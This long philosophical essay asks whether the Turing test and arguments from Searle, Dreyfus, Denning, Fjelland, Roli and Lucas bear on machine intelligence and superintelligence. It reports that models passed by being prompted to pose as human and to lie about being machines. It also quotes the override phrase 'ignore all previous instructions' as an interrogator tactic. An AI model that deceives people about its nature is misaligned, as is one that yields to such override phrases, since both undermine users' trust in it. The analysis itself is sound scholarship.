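The usual objection to the Turing test is that people are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people type and turning their words into questions. Some users reacted as though it understood them, and the tendency to attribute a mind to a simple program became known as the ELIZA effect. Rapaport describes a conversation in which the user played Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA repeated an earlier remark, and the chance combination of two sentences made the user see the play in a new way. Rapaport thinks we learn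 more about the user from this than about ELIZA.

Interrogators can also make mistakes for better reasons. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their work, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that interrogators picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person 23 per cent of the time. Many of them did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from a modern chatbot.

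Better interrogators would solve that problem, but not the one that the philosopher Ned Block raised in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, all written down in advance by its programmers. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as well as its programmers do on any subject, and would pass the test. Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because all it does is look things up.

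Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator could sensibly type any of M messages at each turn, and gets k turns, the machine needs about Mᵏ stored replies. Let M be a billion, which is modest for messages of up to 300 characters, and let k be 11, about the number of turns an interrogator had in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games:

Mᵏ = (10⁹)¹¹ = 10⁹⁹

A table of replies for every possible test conversation would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed, consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 4 × 10¹¹. It can't hold such a table, so it must be working out replies to messages that nobody has answered for it in advance.

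Block argued that intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to hold a sensible conversation. An imaginary counterexample is enough for this argument, so it doesn't matter whether his lookup machine could be built. He seems to be right, but passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence, just as a fever is evidence of infection. We can only test machines that someone has managed to build, and for those, a long and searching conversation rules out mere lookup.

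A short, bland conversation cannot rule out a machine that only looks up stored replies. Suppose the interrogator chooses from a thousand kinds of message at each turn and gets four turns, which was typical of the five-minute games. The machine would then need about 10¹² replies, which would fit on a few shelves of hard disks. Writing them would be an enormous job, but the short game is close to one that a machine could win without any intelligence.

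### Human quirks and lies

Other critics think the test is too hard because it demands things that have little to do with intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French made the best-known case in 1990. He imagined an interrogator asking witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a new breakfast cereal. Most people would call it terrible without being able to say why, because their answer comes from thousands of half-conscious associations between sounds, words and food. The interrogator could survey people beforehand and compare their ratings with the witnesses'. French thought only a machine that had experienced the world as we have could match people's answers to such questions.

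He compared the Turing test to one devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They count something as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and bats fail.

French's comparison still holds, but his prediction has not held up well. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text by people who have those associations, and it picks up many of them without having had the experiences behind them. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies that Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried, perhaps because so many people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. However, few tried these tactics, and those who did may just have been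 better interrogators.

The test also rewards lying. In 19 per cent of the games, the interrogator asked the witnesses whether they were human. A machine that answered honestly would lose, however intelligent it was. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) proposes replacing the test with a community's judgements about which systems are intelligent.

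Turing's original comparison partly answers this, because the man in his game has to lie too. A machine that does as well as the man has overcome the same handicap. In the modern version the human witness tells the truth, so only the machine has this handicap. Lying well takes some skill, because the machine has to work out what an ordinary person would not know. But this skill is very specific, so a low score is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities.

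### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with the person on one side and the machine on the other, and sent the first message to each. The researchers delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that its speed would not reveal which witness it was. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

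The language models worked from one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and some facts that the human players would know. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

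| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at spotting it. Both models passed in both groups when given the persona. With the basic prompt, they passed among the Prolific workers but failed among the undergraduates, who may have had an advantage because they could ask about campus life. A score near 50 per cent could also mean that interrogators weren't trying, so the researchers included ELIZA as a check. Most interrogators spotted it, which suggests they were paying some attention. But ELIZA still fooled 27 per cent of interrogators on Prolific, so fooling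 30 per cent would mean little.

Five minutes is not long, so Jones and Bergen ran the game again for fifteen minutes with 205 new Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMa's score was nine percentage points lower than with Prolific workers in the five-minute game. The drop could easily be chance, but it could also mean that more time helps the interrogator a little.

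The conversations differed a lot from the one Turing had imagined. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited the witness's writing style to justify their choice. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so Turing's imagined witness, which got a sum wrong, would have done well.

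Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, which is odd because they would have chosen it only about half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person. Reversing every verdict would have made them right nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and the model fitted that idea better than most real people did. They suggest that real people might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

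This is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone because it has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. If interrogators expect a machine to write in polished sentences, and slang removes their suspicion, then slang is a superficial trick that can make a model seem more human than an actual person. Tricks probably don't explain the whole score, since the model still had to keep up a coherent conversation for five minutes. But this experiment can't separate how much of the score came from coherence and how much from slang.

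### An experiment with the opposite result

Another team followed Turing's text more closely and got a very different result. They played the game with GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit, and also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark. In 37 trials of each game, only one interrogator mistook the machine for the human.

GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed in San Diego. The closest model tested there, GPT-4o, won only 21 per cent of its games with the basic prompt. Jones and Bergen also picked their winning persona and models after trying five prompts and seven models, and the persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's score. The choice of model and prompt could therefore account for most of the gap. Unlimited time probably explains some of the rest, because a suspicious interrogator can keep asking questions until the machine makes a revealing mistake.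 However, the fifteen-minute games suggest that GPT-5 would not have made one quickly.

The teams also used different pass marks. Jones and Bergen compared the machine's score with 50 per cent, and the other team compared it with how often a man passes for a woman. The choice of pass mark could decide whether a machine that scored 40 per cent passed, but one success in 37 fails by either standard.

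The two results are compatible because an older model failed a long game, while newer ones with a carefully chosen persona passed a shorter one. Rapaport says that the Turing test is a family of similar tests rather than a single test, and that it would be better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. No machine in either experiment has done that.

### Raising the bar, or reading it properly

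A February 2026 comment in *Nature*, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", argued that it does. On this view, people who still say no are changing the criteria for intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how we raise the bar for a human skill whenever AI reaches it. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports that Google's James Manyika said "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" at a conference in Cambridge for the test's 75th anniversary.

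The complaint has some merit, since a critic who would have accepted a pass in 1990 and now dismisses it should explain why. But several of the objections are older than the machines that passed. Block and French wrote when no program was close to passing, and their objections would have needed no changes in 2025. In eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell compares fluent language to chess, which people also took as a sure sign of general intelligence until a machine became good at it.

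Rapaport treats a pass as a judge's response to what a system produces, so it depends partly on the judge, just as winning a cooking contest depends partly on whether the judges like blue cheese. He distinguishes credulous judges, who chat amiably with the system and take it at face value, from incredulous ones, who know what intelligence requires and probe for it. Language models have passed with credulous judges, who include most of the public, but have so far failed with incredulous ones. Rapaport expects AI to be able to succeed eventually, because nobody has shown that any essential part of thinking is uncomputable.

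Rapaport's incredulous judge works from a list of 18 requirements, including memory, planning, caring about truth and learning from experience. Some entries quickly became outdated. In January 2026 Rapaport saw no evidence that language models could make plans for themselves to carry out, but by December agents were routinely doing so on software jobs lasting a day or more. He had warned that this might happen, since the models' abilities seemed to advance almost daily. Other requirements, such as learning continually from experience, are still worth testing in a machine, but five minutes of small talk would never test them.

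Rapaport insists that only a system's output counts, not how the system produces it. Several people at the Cambridge conference disagreed. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl report in *From Imitation to Insight* a common call for tests that examine the processes behind a model's behaviour and how well it learns under constraints. Block's machine supports the critics up to a point. If we knew that a system had looked up all its answers, we would stop expecting it to cope with a question that wasn't in the table. Knowing how a system works is useful mainly for predicting what else it can do.

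Others want to stop comparing machines with people. In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published an article in *Science* on what should succeed the test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), published by CHIA, a Cambridge research centre that one of them works with, summarises three proposals from the article. Evaluators would ask whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it makes people more capable or lets their skills decay, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These are good questions for somebody deciding whether to use a system, but answering them would not show whether machines could come to exceed people at nearly everything. The article also rejects the idea of AI progress as a single ladder up to human level and beyond, but machines could exceed people at nearly everything without such a ladder if they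 got far enough ahead in almost every separate ability.

Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, agrees in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI. Ng proposes replacing it with a "Turing-AGI Test" that still compares machines with people.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Turing had left so much open that the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*.

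A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on the committee or name somebody to fill it, and those two members choose the third. Each judge then interviews all three foils and the computer by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. All four candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

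- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 3. Its median is 3, so it needs two of the foils to have medians of 3 or lower. It has to seem at least as human as most of the real people, to judges who have had two hours to expose it. With so few judges, even a perfect imitator might easily end up in the lower half of the ranking by chance.

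The San Diego games do not settle the bet, because they were much shorter and their interrogators were ordinary students and paid volunteers. Kurzweil has consistently held to a strict standard, even though an early win would suit him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed in 2014 and expected a long period of such dubious claims. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that fifteen minutes would not be enough and that a valid test would go on for hours. He also said it was unclear what a pass would imply about consciousness.

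The bet remains open, and forecasters lean towards Kurzweil to different degrees. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a machine passes under these rules before 2030 at 85 per cent (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A month later, traders on the play-money market Manifold put it at 52 per cent (*Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*). Metaculus forecasters estimated that a machine would first pass a related test, which is long, informed and adversarial, in May 2029 (*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, 2022). These forecasts are about a year old. The main obstacle by 2029 may be that developers have little reason to build a machine that makes convincing mistakes and denies being a machine for two hours.

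### What follows for superintelligence

GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with one prompt and 73 per cent with another, although its knowledge and ability to reason were the same both times. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out what it takes to appear human. Because the score doubled without any increase in general intelligence, a pass in a five-minute game can't be good evidence that a machine has reached AGI.

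A win under Kurzweil and Kapor's rules would be much better evidence, because judges with two hours can ask a machine to learn a new game, defend an argument or explain a joke. Even a two-hour test would leave out anything that takes days, such as learning a job. No version of the test could identify a superintelligence, because a machine passes by seeming like an ordinary person, and one that far exceeded the best humans would have to hide most of its abilities to do that.

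Failing the Turing test shows even less than passing it. A machine might fail because it is honest, because it writes too well, or because nobody gave it the right persona. A machine that is bad at small talk could still help to set off an intelligence explosion. Another study, which ran more than 72,000 short imitation tests on language and vision, found hardly any correlation between how well a system passed as human and how well it scored on conventional performance measures.

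The GPT-5 results count against the view that a computer could never sustain a humanlike conversation, even for fifteen minutes with a stranger. Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine dialogue has to rest on longer and more demanding conversations than these.

Superintelligence, as Good and Chalmers use the idea, depends on what a machine can do, so the objection that a machine is only imitating intelligence doesn't rule it out by itself. John Searle made that objection with his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols that he doesn't understand. But if Block's impossible machine could look up designs for better computers as easily as it looks up replies in a conversation, it could start an intelligence explosion without understanding anything. To show that superintelligence will never arise, a sceptic has to show that a machine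 without real understanding must eventually fail at something that people can do.

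## Whether computation can yield understanding without a body

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a program that answers questions as well as a person does, and argued that running it would still not produce understanding. This thought experiment, the Chinese room, is the best-known objection to machine understanding, but Searle never claimed that a machine without understanding must fail at some task. Hubert Dreyfus, his colleague at Berkeley, thought computers would fail at ordinary human tasks because they have no body and no place in human life. His claim matters more for superintelligence, and several recent critics agree with him.

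### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Anyone who hears this will say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions whether he did. Schank's program could print the same answer because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the story.

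Searle, who knew no Chinese, pictured himself locked in a room with a heap of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese. He identifies the characters purely by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters out. Without his knowing it, the papers coming in contain stories and questions, and the papers going out contain answers. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument runs:

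1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person can follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.
4. Brains do produce understanding.
5. So brains don't produce it merely by running a program, and any machine that understands must share whatever powers of the brain do produce it.

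Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought that an artificial nervous system, perhaps with a different chemistry, might think too. His conclusion is limited to programs, but it covers all of them. In a 1999 review of a book by Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he added that it also applies to neural networks, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

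### The system, the robot and the water pipes

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (Searle, the rules and the paper) understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That doesn't settle the matter. After memorising everything, he could write in Chinese that the man in the story never ate the hamburger, but if we asked him in English, he would have no idea that the story was about food. His head would contain information that he couldn't use or report in English, so his sincere "I don't understand" may not be true of everything happening in it. Searle replied that the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another, but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute.

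The task is also so large that few of us have reliable intuitions about what the process could or couldn't understand. To produce one piece of a word, LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers. A man doing one operation per second, without sleep, would need about 26,000 years. Doubt about our intuitions weakens Searle's second and third steps, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

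Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. If he is right, giving a computer a body doesn't help it understand. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking takes more than handling symbols.

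A third group proposed a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker, synapse by synapse. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and a man who opens and shuts the valves according to the rules. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but leave out the brain's power to produce understanding. His opponents think the pattern is what produces understanding. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure will also duplicate our understanding. Nobody has an experiment that would decide between them, since both sides expect the pipes to give the same answers.

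### Competence without understanding

Competence is the ability to do a task reliably, including in unfamiliar cases. Understanding, in Searle's sense, is knowing what the symbols one handles are about. The two usually go together in people, but Searle deliberately separates them by stipulating that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Because his argument assumes this level of performance, it can't be used to show that a system without understanding must perform worse.

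In 1999, Searle granted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about what computers would do, for the sake of argument, and called them irrelevant to consciousness. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second and scored the final ones on about 8,000 factors. Searle imagined a man who can't play chess following a skilfully written rulebook to work with symbols that mean nothing to him. The man would win without understanding anything about chess.

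Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the literal sense, only something with a mental life can be intelligent, so Deep Blue has no intelligence. In a looser sense, a machine is more intelligent than we are at chess if it "can produce better results". Good's argument needs only the looser sense, because it depends on what machines can design.

We can adapt Searle's Chinese room to show that the room could improve a program's design without anyone inside knowing what the symbols mean. Suppose the symbols encode the design of a learning program and its test results. The man follows a rulebook to produce symbols that encode a changed design. People outside run it, measure whether it learns faster, and pass the new results back in. If the rulebook is good enough, the designs keep improving, and eventually one of them is a better rulebook. The Chinese room has no bearing on whether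 anyone could write such a rulebook, which is a serious question.

Searle liked to compare a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which can't digest a pizza. The comparison may work for consciousness, if brains make consciousness as stomachs make digestive juices. It works badly for engineering, because a workable chip design is real even if a simulated engineer produced it.

In 2014 Searle reviewed a book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his verdict that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He therefore saw no real danger that they would rise up and kill us. He accepted that behaviour is enough "for many purposes", such as flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. But he argued that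 a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which requires consciousness.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answered that the danger lies in what machines do, whether or not they are conscious. MIRI points out that Bostrom had explicitly made no assumption about consciousness, and gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its code was defective, not malicious. Searle may be right that an unconscious machine can't hate us, but that doesn't mean it can't harm us, let alone that nobody could build it.

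Consciousness might still be necessary for some ability, such as planning or predicting other people. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. However, such a finding would show a limit on what programs can do, and it would contradict Searle's own assumption that a program could match a native speaker.

### Dreyfus on know-how

Dreyfus did argue that programs would fall short. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a leading AI project, hired him as a consultant, and he responded with a report comparing AI to alchemy. According to Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, the project's leaders called it nonsense and didn't want it published, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His argument has roughly this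 form:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends largely on know-how that people can't put into words.
2. They get this know-how from having a body, growing up in a culture, and being in situations where some things matter to them and others don't.
3. A computer has only the facts and rules that programmers write down for it.
4. So a computer can't acquire general intelligence.

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard example of know-how. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, into a curve that brings the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

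Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied this to expertise in general. People follow explicit rules as beginners but mostly stop doing so by the time they are experts. When experts try to state rules for what they do, they tend to fall back to a lower level of skill, so a program built from their statements won't perform like an expert.

Some of Dreyfus's specific doubts proved wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do. An early reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that a chess program called MacHack had beaten Dreyfus. But Dreyfus was right about the main research programme of his day, whose hand-written rules never captured common sense.

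The third premise no longer holds, because a neural network learns from examples and its developers can't fully state what it has learned. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that DeepMind's program AlphaGo refutes the simple version of the argument. Experts at the board game go often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". AlphaGo learned the game from 150,000 games by skilled players and then by playing earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

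In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, the Dreyfus brothers distinguished researchers who wanted to write a formal description of the world from those who wanted to simulate neurons and let them learn. They had more sympathy for the second approach, but doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had needs and a body like ours.

So the argument now depends on the second premise. A network that generalises in unfamiliar ways may misjudge a conversation, but it isn't obvious why this should limit it in mathematics or chip design. It can also learn from the enormous written record left by people with bodies. To rule out superintelligence, Dreyfus would need to show that there are many intellectual tasks that nobody could learn from such records or from a robot's sensors. Manual skills such as plumbing are much better candidates than any task in designing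 AI.

Late in life, Dreyfus accused the AI field of a "first-step fallacy", which *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes as wildly extrapolating from early success. That is a fair warning to forecasters, but it gives no reason to think a later step is impossible.

### Denning's representation problem

The computer scientist Peter Denning (2026) argues in *Turing's Mistake* that tacit knowledge (Polanyi's term for what we know but can't put into words) is essential to human intelligence and that machines can never have it. In his view, Turing was wrong to suppose that intelligence could exist without a body, and so in software.

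The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, argues that a computer can work only with what somebody has encoded in a physical form it can process, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode because we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to find it. Denning's evidence includes Cyc, a project that compiled 25 million entries of common-sense facts over 40 years without acquiring enough common sense to make expert systems into experts. He excludes robots because they have no biological body. A robot might watch and imitate a great violinist, but it couldn't grasp how the violinist feels.

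Cyc is good evidence that writing common sense down by hand fails, as Dreyfus predicted, but it is little evidence about whether machines can learn it. Our own tacit knowledge presumably has some physical form in the brain and body, so the difficulty is that we don't know how to write it out, and training doesn't require us to. Denning himself says that neural networks will develop machine tacit knowledge that people can't understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody can articulate, and Denning has to show that such knowledge could never enable a machine to do what our tacit knowledge enables us to do.

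The violinist example doesn't show this, because a robot that played beautifully and felt nothing would lack something important but still be competent at the violin. Denning expects networks of AI agents to cause severe problems without ever reaching human-level intelligence, and he considers that a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

### Fjelland on causes

Fjelland gives a more specific reason why a body might matter. Human-like intelligence needs knowledge of causes, he argues, and data can supply only correlations. Suppose an effect E is more common when C is present:

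P(E | C) > P(E | not-C)

If one thing is more common when another is present, the reverse is also true, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which causes which, or whether something else causes both. In one reported case, a program told huskies from wolves with 90 per cent accuracy, but it turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

Fjelland argues that we have to intervene to find a cause. In London around 1850, the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households supplied by a company that took its water from a polluted part of the Thames, compared with 37 for a rival company. He then had a suspect pump closed, and according to Fjelland the epidemic ended. Fjelland concludes that computers can't handle causes because they "are not in the world" and so can't intervene.

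But intervening requires only the ability to change one thing and observe what happens. A robot can do that, and so can a program with no body, as long as it is changing software. A program that alters one line of a learning algorithm, keeps everything else fixed and compares the results is running a controlled experiment, and AI agents now do this routinely. Such experiments also provide the causal knowledge that a machine would most need to improve itself.

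Intervention isn't always necessary to learn what causes what, either. Fjelland points out that researchers compared people who had lung cancer with people who didn't and looked for differences in their past, instead of waiting decades for a trial in which one group took up smoking and another didn't. Most of us know that smoking causes cancer because we read it.

To exclude robots as well, Fjelland relies on the broader premise that a computer would have to grow up and belong to a culture. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched. They get worse whatever he does. Roszak then reveals that the psychiatrist's office is in Buchenwald. Somebody who didn't know where the patients were couldn't explain their condition, however much they knew about brain chemistry.

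Roszak's example is powerful, but his readers get the missing context from a single word. Fjelland could answer that the word affects us because we can imagine being prisoners. We may well need to imagine that to feel compassion, but we only need to know what a concentration camp is to see why the treatment is failing and what would have to change.

### New uses for an engine block

The most ambitious of these arguments comes from a computer scientist and two biologists. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. They argue:

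1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only draw out what is already implicit in the categories it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can find a truly new use, and no computer can have general intelligence.

They apply this to robots too, because an algorithm controls the robot. In their example, a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that this discovery brought it closer to opening the coconut, while pushing the block to the left did not. A living thing can tell what is relevant because it has to keep itself alive, and so wants things. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also bases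 the difference on organisms' ability to set their own goals.

The third premise is the weak one. A program can find a use that appears on no list, just as somebody with 26 letters can write a sentence that nobody has written before. Suppose a robot chooses between ten movements every second. In a hundred seconds it can act in 10¹⁰⁰ different ways, including every use of an engine block that its body could manage in that time, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Finding the good ones is a search problem that may be very hard, but showing that it is hard would not show that it is impossible to compute.

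Learning helps guide the search. A robot that has seen stones break nuts could try the engine block early on. Roli and colleagues would say that this use was already implicit in what the robot knew, and so wasn't new. By that standard, a person who has cracked a nut with a stone doesn't discover anything new by using an engine block either. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* describes an approach in which a robot explores its surroundings and builds its own representation of what it can do with the things there. This is much simpler than improvising with car parts, but the robot does it without being given a finished list of uses.

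Roli and colleagues also object that designers choose the score a learning program is trained to improve, so the program never has goals of its own. This may be true, but a machine could still pursue someone else's goal better than any person could. An engineer who works only on problems her employer sets isn't less capable because of it.

Roli and colleagues extend the argument to mathematics. They hold that insight "is not algorithmic", and cite Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Roli and colleagues could call that mimicry, since they expect algorithms to fool us by mimicking creative behaviour. They consider the objection that perhaps no experiment could distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a real agent, and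 reply that their account of living things explains more. But if mimicry can include proving new theorems, being a mimic doesn't limit what a machine can achieve.

They say that nothing equivalent to a Turing machine can be an artificial general intelligence, but they don't claim that people could never make one. They suggest that engineers might get around the limit by building robots out of living cells.

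## Whether Gödel's theorem sets minds above machines

Roli and colleagues hold that no algorithm can have mathematical insight, but they don't offer a mathematical proof. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought there was one. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that minds can't be machines because of a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two popular books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Most mathematical logicians think the argument fails, according to Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (2020).

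### A true sentence that a system can't prove

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A computer can check any proof in it step by step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers.

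Gödel found such a statement by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, which we can use as powers of the first three primes:

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so we can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. The system can then use arithmetic to work out whether one number encodes a proof of the formula with another number, just as it can work out whether one number divides another.

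Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. Consider this formula:

*No number encodes a proof of the sentence you get by putting y into formula number y.*

The formula has its own number, say n. If we put n in place of y, we get a sentence, G, about the sentence you get by putting n into formula number n. That sentence is G itself, so G is true exactly when the system can't prove G.

Suppose the system did prove G. The proof would have a number, and the system could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. It would then have proved that G is false as well, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means G is true.

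The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove that *if* it is consistent, G is true. If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's game

Lucas's argument has five steps:

1. A machine follows definite rules from a definite set of starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
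2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it can't produce that system's Gödel sentence.
3. We can see that the sentence is true.
4. So we are not that machine.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

An obvious response is to add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but this makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences by a rule has one that it can't prove, because the rule is part of its program. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine, Lucas finds a truth that it can't produce, and his opponent may then try another machine.

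Krajewski argues that anyone who plays this game systematically falls into contradiction or argues in a circle. Suppose Lucas finds his answers by following a rule. That rule is a program, so his opponent can specify it as the next machine. If the rule leads Lucas to assert that machine's Gödel sentence, the machine asserts it too and is therefore inconsistent. If Lucas says he follows no rule, he assumes what he set out to prove.

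### Turing's answer, and machines that change their minds

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had already discussed a version of the argument, which he called the mathematical objection. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are questions about machines that it will get wrong or never answer. Turing replied that people had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine on such a question does not show that a person can outdo all machines at once.

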